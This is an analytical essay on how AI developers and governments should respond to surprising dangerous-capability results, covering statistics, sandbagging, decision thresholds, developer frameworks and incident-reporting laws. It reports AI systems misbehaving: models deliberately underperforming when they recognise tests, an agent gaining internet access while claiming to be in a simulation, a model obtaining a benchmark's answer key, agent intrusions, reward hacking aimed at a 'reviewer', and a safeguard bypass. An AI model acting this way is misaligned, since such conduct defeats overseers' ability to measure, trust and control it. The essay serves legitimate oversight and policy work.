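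Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence, though not quite as strong as the size of the search implies, because the people who designed it already knew what the four incidents looked like, and an AI reviewer can make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. AI reviewers may do better if they first see the model's actions without its explanations.

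### When a result does not come back

Evaluators sometimes drop a surprising result because they can't reproduce it. As the research model's lucky restraint shows, one more run may be weak evidence of what a model usually does, and the same is true of what it can do. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, ten independent attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The table gives the same calculation for other rates. The last row uses the rate at which Claude obtained BrowseComp's answer key, 2 in 1,266.

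| True rate per attempt | Chance that ten repeats show nothing | Repeats needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.16% | 98% | About 1,900 |

Even a rerun of all 1,266 BrowseComp problems would have had about a one in seven chance of producing no successful decryption. Someone who also looked for failed attempts would almost certainly have found some, since there were 18 attempts in all. Looking for attempts is therefore often a better way to check a rare behaviour than waiting for another success.

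Suppose evaluators think there is an even chance that a success was real, and that a model with the ability would succeed one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, ten failures in a row lower the probability that the success was real from 50% to about 26%. That is a substantial drop, but hardly enough to end the investigation. Even a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker if failed attempts require few resources and go unnoticed. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is about 95%.

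A repeat can also fail because the evaluators did less to bring out the ability. They may use a smaller budget, leave out a tool or switch on safeguards that were off the first time. OpenAI attributes the July intrusion mainly to agents that used a very large amount of reasoning effort, so a rerun with less effort might not have reproduced it. On BrowseComp, the detector flagged 11 answers from the team of agents and only three from the single agent. With numbers this small, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, but it would still be unwise to check the team's result by rerunning the single agent.

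Settings can greatly change how often a behaviour appears. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold with the harness and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. That figure measures the models' conduct, not their skill. If the behaviour originally appeared in one run in ten, it might appear in only one in a thousand under those settings, and a hundred attempts to reproduce it would then show nothing about 90% of the time. The model's weights would be the same, so anyone who could remove those settings would get the original behaviour back.

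Some reruns cannot show the behaviour. After Anthropic blocked the known leaks on BrowseComp, the new results were informative about Claude's skill at web research but much less so about whether it would look for an answer key again, because the routes that had worked were closed. To test that, evaluators would have to leave a harmless decoy key where Claude could find it.

The most useful first repeat uses the same model version, tools, instructions and budget as the original run, in an environment that the model can't damage. After that, evaluators can change one setting at a time. If the result doesn't return, they should record how many attempts they made and what those attempts rule out. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as high as 26%, so evaluators should report the result as "not reproduced in ten attempts with the original settings"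 rather than as a "false alarm".

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also do worse the second time because it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then underperforms on purpose (sandbagging), the repeat test will understate its ability no matter how many attempts it gets.

Models were already good at telling tests from real work in 2025. The Decoder cites a study by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and MATS, a research training programme. In that study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 in scenarios where it worked as an agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o close behind. Those models are well behind the current ones, but the evidence on this year's models is less clear. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark stated that it was being tested at the highest rate Apollo had ever seen.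 The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, described the scenarios as classic traps, and deliberately underperformed so that Meta would still deploy it. The article also reports that researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos found it recognising tests and changing its behaviour without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

People draw different conclusions from such findings. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* is more pessimistic, arguing that they undermine tests of ability as well as tests of conduct. It cites METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which evaluation awareness was METR's main concern about the alignment evidence and METR answered "Uncertain" on the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, adds that developers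 may not be able to filter the problem out. In one small experiment, researchers filtered the early training data to remove every example that showed awareness, but awareness still rose as training continued. The speaker expects this to happen by default to any developer that trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

*Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* reports that, in about 32,000 responses from six models, test-like wording in a prompt predicted changes in refusal rates better than anything the models said about being tested. These results are correlations, and refusing is not the same as sandbagging, but they give evaluators reason not to simply discard the transcripts in which a model mentions a test and trust the rest.

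A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise or lower its score. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. A model that helps with a simulated attack because it thinks the attack is fake may score higher than it would if it thought the attack was real. So if a score drops on the second run, the model may have the same skill but have hidden it the second time, or been unusually willing to help the first time.

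Anthropic had a version of this problem when it tried to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had said the same thing while on the real internet, so the statement is a poor guide to what a model would do there. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results outside the simulation.

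To check for suspected sandbagging, evaluators can compare a model's performance on dangerous tasks with its performance on harmless ones that need similar skills. If it suddenly does badly at attacking a network but still repairs equally difficult software, it may be holding back. A leak that inflated only the earlier hacking score would produce the same pattern, so evaluators need to check for leaks first. If they have access to the model's weights, they can also use the method in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* identified patterns of internal activity associated with test awareness, used them to make models more or less aware, and measured how performance changed. A score that rises when awareness falls would be good evidence of a hidden ability. If the score doesn't rise, the ability may be absent, or the evaluators may have adjusted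 the wrong pattern.

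## False alarms against late responses

Evaluators who can neither confirm nor rule out a dangerous ability still have to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. Acting will be a false alarm if the ability is absent, while waiting will delay the response if it is real.

### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the ability is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

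*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. Someone who acts at a probability just above that will be wrong about 50 times out of 51, but will still cause slightly less harm on average than someone who waits.

C_miss should include only the loss that acting would prevent, minus the loss the measure causes when the ability is real. If a model's weights are already on the public internet, closing the developer's website prevents very little, so C_miss for that measure is small even if the model is extremely dangerous.

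### Why cheap measures come first

Because the costs differ, each measure has its own threshold. The figures below are invented and can stand for any unit of cost.

| Measure | Cost if the ability is absent | Loss prevented if it is real | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the test environment's internet connection | 5 | 2,000 | 0.25% |
| Hold back access for new users | 600 | 4,000 | 13% |
| Withdraw the model from existing users | 3,000 | 5,000 | 37.5% |

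In the earlier example, 5% of models had the dangerous ability. One flag raised the probability to 32%, and an independent test then moved it to 88% if positive or 9% if negative. The developer should cut the internet connection before it sees any flag, since 5% is far above the 0.25% threshold for doing so. Anthropic now asks its outside partners to do roughly this, by running cybersecurity evaluations without internet access unless the test requires it. One flag is enough to delay access for new users. The developer should withdraw the model only after a positive result from the independent test, and can let new users in if the result is negative.

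Measures also overlap. If the first two already prevent 2,000 of the 5,000 that withdrawal would have prevented, withdrawal would prevent only 3,000 more, and its threshold rises to 50%.

Reversible measures also have the advantage that people can end them as soon as checks show a false alarm. Some steps can't be reversed. Lawfare notes that policymakers may have no remedy once a developer has published a model's weights or chips have left the country. A short delay before such a step is often worthwhile even if the capability is unlikely to be real.

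### When another check is worth the wait

A further check is useful only if its result could change the decision. No realistic result would take the probability below 0.25%, so waiting for one before cutting the internet connection would add risk with no benefit. A further check could, however, change the decision about withdrawing the model. At 32%, withdrawing it at once has an expected loss of 0.68 × 3,000 = 2,040, compared with 0.32 × 5,000 = 1,600 for leaving it in use, so the developer should not withdraw it without more evidence.

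Now suppose the developer runs the independent test, which detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and withdraws the model only if the result is positive. It will withdraw a harmless model 3.4% of the time and leave a dangerous one in use 6.4% of the time. The expected cost is

0.034 × 3,000 + 0.064 × 5,000 ≈ 420.

The test therefore saves about 1,180, before counting the delay. Suppose the test takes ten days and each day that a dangerous model stays in use adds 100 to the loss. The delay matters in the 25.6% of cases where the model is dangerous and the test catches it, so it adds about 256 to the expected loss. The total is still less than half of 1,600. With these numbers, the test would be worth waiting for if it took less than about 46 days.

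If most false flags come from leaked answers, running the original test again would not change this decision, because another positive result would raise the probability only to 37%, just short of the threshold.

Provisional measures also give the developer more time to check. If holding back new users halves the risk from each day of waiting, the developer can wait about twice as long for a good test at the same total risk.

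### How fast a reliable alarm can be

A developer that tests its models continually gets results one after another and has to notice when they change. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. E. S. Page proposed the standard method in 1954, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, for factories that wanted to know when a machine had started to turn out bad parts. It keeps a running total:

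*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln[*f*₁(*x*ₙ) ÷ *f*₀(*x*ₙ)]).

Here *f*₀ is the probability of the latest result *x*ₙ if nothing has changed, and *f*₁ is its probability after the change. A result raises the total if it is more probable under *f*₁ than under *f*₀ and lowers it if it is less probable, but the total never falls below zero. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a set level.

Suppose a model used to solve 10% of a certain kind of task, and the developer wants to know if the rate has risen to 50%. Each success adds ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.61 to a running total, and each failure subtracts 0.59. With an alarm level of ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9, five successes in a row are enough to set it off and four are not.

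Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that when false alarms have to be rare, no method has a much shorter worst-case delay than Page's. The expected delay is roughly

ln(mean time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation.

The information is the average amount each result adds to the total after the change, measured in nats. A rise from 10% to 50% gives about 0.5 nats per run. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 runs, the delay is 6.9 ÷ 0.5, or about 14 runs. For one per 10,000, it is about 18 runs. Albert Shiryaev had studied a related version in the early 1960s, in which people start with a probability for when the change will happen and minimise the average delay instead of the worst one.

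Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five runs. That is worth the wait if a run takes minutes. If each run is a week-long laboratory experiment, 14 runs already take more than three months.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows both success rates, that the change is sudden and lasting, and above all that the observations are independent. If runs come in groups of five that always succeed or fail together because they share a task, one successful group is enough to set off the alarm. At a 10% success rate, that happens about once in 50 runs, when the developer expected no more than one false alarm in 1,000. Small changes also take much longer to detect. A rise from 10% to 20% gives only 0.044 nats per run, so the delay grows to about 155 runs even with a detector designed for it. The developer also can't identify the cause from the alarm,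 since a leak that begins on a particular day produces the same pattern as a new ability.

### What false alarms have cost

In early 1976, an outbreak of swine flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, killed one soldier and made about a dozen others ill. Blood tests suggested the virus had infected a couple of hundred more. It resembled the one experts then associated with the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and vaccination began in October. By then nobody had found further spread from Fort Dix. The government stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million vaccinations, because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Investigators later estimated the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies about 400 extra cases.

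The pertussis response in New Hampshire came from a laboratory error, but here the soldiers really had the virus, and officials were wrong about what it would do next. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating the manufacture and use of the vaccine as a single decision. Manufacture had to start in the spring for any vaccine to be ready by winter, and a stockpile would have wasted only money. Injecting people could harm them and could not be undone, and officials had six months to watch for new cases before they began.

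David Sencer, who ran CDC at the time, replied that flu can cross a country faster than nurses can vaccinate people, so stockpiled vaccine might have come too late. He and Donald Millar still defended the programme thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), arguing that overreaction is the better mistake when lives are at stake. This argument supports a low threshold for acting in March more strongly than it supports going ahead in October, after half a year without further spread.

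False alarms may also reduce trust in later warnings. Tornadoes are a useful test because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and some counties get many more than others. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. However, places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the study could not fully control for.

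Surveys have been less consistent. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Residents overestimated how accurate warnings were, and their estimates did not correlate with the local record. False alarms they hadn't noticed couldn't have reduced their trust. However, the survey relied on people's own reports of what they do, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted casualties.

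Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015) that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would respond to a future warning. The study covered missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so an agency that stays silent to protect its credibility can still lose it by missing a real event.

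The tornado studies suggest that false alarms cause a negligible to moderate loss of credibility. The loss could be worse for AI, because the few managers and officials who receive such alarms will remember each one. But unlike people sheltering from a tornado, they can also read the evidence behind an alarm.

### What delay has cost

In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated the harm caused by delay. They fitted a model of transmission between American counties to reported cases, deaths and travel data, then reran it with the same control measures starting earlier. In the version released that May, starting one week earlier prevented 55% of the deaths reported by May 3 (95% interval 46% to 62%), which means that a week's delay more than doubled the number of deaths.

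The simulation assumes that people would have obeyed the same measures a week sooner, when fewer of them had seen the danger, and it leaves out the harm an extra week of restrictions would have done. It also covers only a pandemic that everyone now knows was real. A fair test of early action would have to include outbreaks that died out, like the one at Fort Dix.

Delay was so harmful because infections multiply. An AI ability doesn't multiply by itself, so the harm from waiting depends more on where the model is. A model in a sealed test environment may be safe to study for weeks. Waiting becomes much riskier when the developer releases the model to the public or publishes its weights, or when the environment turns out not to be sealed, as OpenAI discovered after its agents had been reaching the internet for weeks.

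### Anthropic's pauses in August 2026

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after intrusions by Claude models, which it disclosed on July 30. It also briefly paused its own cybersecurity evaluations, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in.

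Anthropic did not stop all training or withdraw any model from the public. By August 31, it had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of the training, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. During the pause, it built a classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the model's command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm usually interrupts only one task, so Anthropic can let the classifier act on weak evidence.

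The company paused before it understood why its models had behaved as they did. When most of the work resumed, it still had only a preliminary diagnosis of biased reasoning and recklessness. This is a good example of acting before investigating, but the pause was easy to justify because real organisations had already suffered intrusions. A developer with only a strange score would find it harder to justify pausing part of its training for several weeks.

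Anthropic has also described taking a smaller measure on weaker evidence. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model showed signs of reward hacking, such as addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. But its staff also dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

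### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government took a much more disruptive step in June, about a day after a report reached a cabinet member. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but adds safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. The alarm was about a safeguard, not a surprising score, and nobody doubted that the underlying model was unusually good at hacking.

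Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of the safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on June 11, during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, which he did that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

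Anthropic says that on June 12 officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using them without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

Officials had apparently checked part of the finding. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* says that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to examine Amazon's work, and that the agency agreed the safeguards could fail. At a hearing in July, the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI when a member of Congress asked who had done the analysis. Kessler also said other departments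 had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

But a bypass isn't necessarily dangerous, and this one justified withdrawing the model only if it gave users hacking help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The obvious check was to try the same tasks on weaker models, but none of these accounts describes the government doing so before the order. Anthropic did, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

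Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can easily repeat the test. According to Ma's *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said that it showed ordinary defensive work and no jailbreak.

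The government's best argument was that it could not be sure this was the only gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Testers had spent thousands of hours on them before the model's release, but Amazon found a way past some of them within days. Officials also had reason to fear what the model could do without them. TechSpot, citing *The Economist*, reports that Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, in an authorised exercise. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration acted reluctantly, after Anthropic refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company, but Anthropic's own sources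 describe an ultimatum with no details of the threat.

Amazon's finding may not have been the only reason for the controls. The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic says that officials did not raise this when they discussed the bypass. Herrera and Nolan add that the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. If these concerns drove the decision, no test of Amazon's prompts could have settled it. The terms for lifting the controls, as quoted in AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), fit that reading because they covered Anthropic's future releases and its duty to report malicious activity, which go well beyond one bypass.

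On the public evidence, the alarm about this bypass was false, or at least greatly exaggerated. Because of it, users lost access for more than two weeks. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software also lost the model, and the first of them got it back only after June 26, so the order weakened some of the defences it was supposed to protect. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

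Both sides had a less disruptive option than a full withdrawal. Anthropic could have blocked all security-related requests to Fable 5 for a few days while CAISI ran the weaker models. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The government could also have asked for that temporary block before it demanded the withdrawal.

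### Confirmation first or precaution first

Anthropic argued in June that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a model, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps and the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. A finding that testers could make about any model is very weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to use a clear legal process based on technical facts.

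False alarms can reduce confidence among the people who send alarms as well as those who receive them. Ma reports that after the order, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government and keep more models to themselves. If so, one false alarm could lead to several misses. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, a newsletter essay about Mythos, accepts that the White House had underrated advanced AI but argues that overreaction could do much more damage.

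In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the burden of proof on the developer. Evaluators can infer from a low score that a model is safe only if they have thought of every important route to harm, chosen tasks that any dangerous model would pass, and brought out everything the model can do. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions and have outside experts review them. They argue that development should stop if a test shows unacceptable danger or the justification is inadequate. Some company policies already contain a milder version, with extra safeguards for abilities that the company can't rule out.

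Their argument is strongest where confirmation is slow and the people doing it want a particular answer. A developer about to release a model has a strong incentive to find faults in a test with alarming results, and may keep finding them until the release date. Waiting for confirmation also relies on the next test being at least as informative as the last, which may not be true if the model has learned to recognise tests.

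However, Barnett and Thiergart also think nobody can yet justify some of these assumptions for harm a model might cause on its own. Applied strictly, their rule would stop the development of high-risk models now, whatever the models scored. That may be the right policy, but it gives no guidance on how to respond to a surprising score.

The case for confirming a capability before acting is stronger for public accusations and withdrawals, but weak for measures that do little harm if mistaken. Anthropic, for example, deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wrong block sends one request to a weaker model, while a wrong withdrawal takes the model away from everyone, so it is consistent to block on slight evidence and require much more before withdrawing a model.

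The two sides also have less to disagree about when independent evidence comes quickly. With Page's method, five more runs make false alarms ten times rarer, so a developer with plenty of fresh tasks can respond quickly and still be credible. The dispute is hardest to settle when all the available tests share the same fault.

After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. To apply the first criterion, people would have had to run the weaker models. But Anthropic promises immediate mitigation of the worst cases only "upon confirmation of severity", which is late for measures with few drawbacks.

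### If the cost ratio is a guess

Nobody knows whether missing a catastrophic ability is five times as bad as a false alarm, or fifty times, or five million, and there are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate the ratio. But a decision often doesn't require the exact ratio. The formula can also be used to calculate how large the ratio would have to be for acting to make sense.

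| Probability that the ability is real | Act if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 times a false alarm |
| 9% | 10 times |
| 32% | 2.1 times |
| 88% | 0.14 times |

After one flag, when the probability is 32%, someone who thinks the ratio is five and someone who thinks it is 5,000 should both act. Almost any plausible guess exceeds the ratio needed to justify cutting an internet connection. But if the measure is withdrawing a popular model and the probability is 9%, sensible people could put the ratio above or below ten, so the decision depends on their guess. The objection is therefore strong against disruptive measures based on weak evidence, which is where people most often appeal to catastrophe to win the argument.

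If someone treats the harm from a miss (C_miss) as unlimited, the threshold falls to zero and any rumour justifies any response. The same reasoning would also rule out the response if it had even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe itself, for example by leaving hospitals or banks without a tool they need to repair their software. A limit on C_miss is also a guess, but without one the formula can't be used to rank any two options.

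People can also choose a ratio to suit the answer they want. A developer that has just built a profitable model will tend to give false alarms more weight, and an agency that would be blamed for an attack will tend to give them less. Writing down a range of ratios for each measure before testing starts makes this harder. If every ratio in the range leads to the same decision, the staff on duty can act without asking anyone. Otherwise, the developer can decide in advance who will make the choice and how long they may take.

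## Who must be told, and when the clock starts

Staff who find a surprising result need to know whom to tell and by when. Inside a developer, company policies mostly determine this, while laws in California, New York and the European Union set deadlines for telling governments. Because the policies mainly cover what a model can do, an alarming score can lead to weeks of work inside the company even when no law requires anyone to report it, since the laws mainly cover harm a model has caused.

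### What sets off a response at three developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every leading model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Each automated test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability, called a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study. It is supposed to consider how sound the test was, so evidence of leaked answers or a faulty scorer should count at this stage. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who make the final decision.

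If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before any formal decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, says the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. One reason is that some tests can help rule out a capability but can't confirm it. A model that fails easy hacking tasks probably can't break into a well-defended network, but passing them doesn't show that it can.

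OpenAI acted on this ground in August 2026 with Astra, an unreleased model. After a few days of internal testing, it concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability, the higher of its two levels. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, for example, reaches that level. OpenAI announced the finding and its precautions the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and promised tests by government agencies and outside safety groups.

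OpenAI responded quickly and was open about the uncertainty. But it continued some work on Astra, whereas its framework prescribes halting further development of a model known to be Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A milder response to a suspected ability is defensible, since less disruptive measures make sense at lower probabilities, but it gives a company a reason to leave a finding at "cannot rule out" for as long as it can.

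Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the levels of ability that the company considers dangerous. When a model reaches one, staff assess it more closely and draw up a response plan. If they find that the model is still far from the dangerous level, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. That is sensible if the old threshold was too low, but a company could also move it to avoid an inconvenient alert.

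Google DeepMind requires different evidence for different capabilities. A model reaches one level if, without extra precautions, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". But a model reaches the level for accelerating AI research only once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially sped up.

The standard for telling governments is stricter. Google DeepMind aims to inform them if it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and it sets no deadline. A suspected ability would not meet that standard, nor would a confirmed one whose risks the company believed it had mitigated. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, says the framework does not specify how escalation works, who can block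 a release or what happens if internal teams disagree.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after "determining" that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. The company has to determine only that the model could pose these risks, so the 30 days can start before the ability is confirmed. But the policy sets no time limit for making that determination. The 30-day rule also covers only risks from automated research and from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, so a surprising biology score on an unreleased model would not trigger it. Hacking ability has no threshold of its own in the policy.

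Anthropic used to rely more on ruling abilities out. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to keep a model on its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The first version also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. It commits the company to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic clearly leads its competitors.

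Ruling abilities out has also become harder. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that such decisions now relied more on subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required this kind of report only for models over the threshold. This was a good response to uncertainty, because the report is useful even if the model lacks the ability.

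| Developer | What starts a response | Does it need a confirmed ability? | When outsiders hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A score above an indicative threshold, or a model that seems likely to cross a capability threshold | No | No fixed deadline; one day in the case of Astra |
| Google DeepMind | A model that reaches an alert threshold | Not for the internal response, but yes before telling governments | No fixed deadline |
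| Anthropic | A determination that a model could pose significantly greater risks | No, but it needs a formal determination | Within 30 days of the determination |

### What the laws require

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets out the main legal duties for staff at AI companies. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

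Under the enacted wording, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer that notices one a year later still has 15 days. An analysis for the California State Assembly instead described the deadline as 15 days from the incident. The clause also doesn't specify how sure the developer has to be. A cautious company would count from the day its staff knew of facts that looked like an incident, but a less cautious one could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished investigating. The clause limits only the time for passing on a report, whereas the International Health Regulations also limit the time for assessing it.

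New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours began when a developer learned of an incident, or of "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred, so the clock would start while checks were still under way. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed changes with lawmakers before signing the act that December, and her office described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred", which might let a developer finish its checks first. Companies would be wise to plan for the earlier start.

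The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, and companies that have not, such as Meta, must show that they comply in some other way. The time allowed depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
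- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Under the EU's rules, the clock starts when developers "become aware of the involvement of their model". They must report even if they only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. Of the three sets of rules, these make it clearest that developers can't wait until they are sure of the cause.

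These deadlines leave time for only some of the nine checks. In 24 hours, staff can save the evidence, write down what happened and read a few transcripts. In 72 hours, they can read the most important transcripts and perhaps repeat some runs. Fifteen days is usually enough to regrade answers, run controls and close a leak. None of the deadlines leaves much time to write fresh tasks or have outsiders replicate the result, so a developer that waited for full confirmation would miss all of them.

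### Abilities without harm

A high test score alone is not a reportable incident under any of these rules. California's definition covers only harm and some cases of deception, and Kodama and Chen describe New York's law as otherwise quite similar to California's. The EU list covers only harms, disruptions and breaches.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Must the developer report an ability that has done no harm? |
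|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, apart from some cases of deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | A "reasonable belief" in the 2025 bill, "determining" in the governor's description | 72 hours | Probably as in California |
| EU code of practice | When developers "become aware" of their model's involvement | 2 to 15 days | No |

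Even the Hugging Face break-in fits California's definition poorly. It killed nobody, and the damage was apparently far below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. SB 53 would probably have covered it only if the agents' conduct counted as deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls. Under the EU code, it would plausibly have been a serious cybersecurity breach, which OpenAI would have had five days to report. But the five days would have started only when OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, more than three weeks after the June alert.

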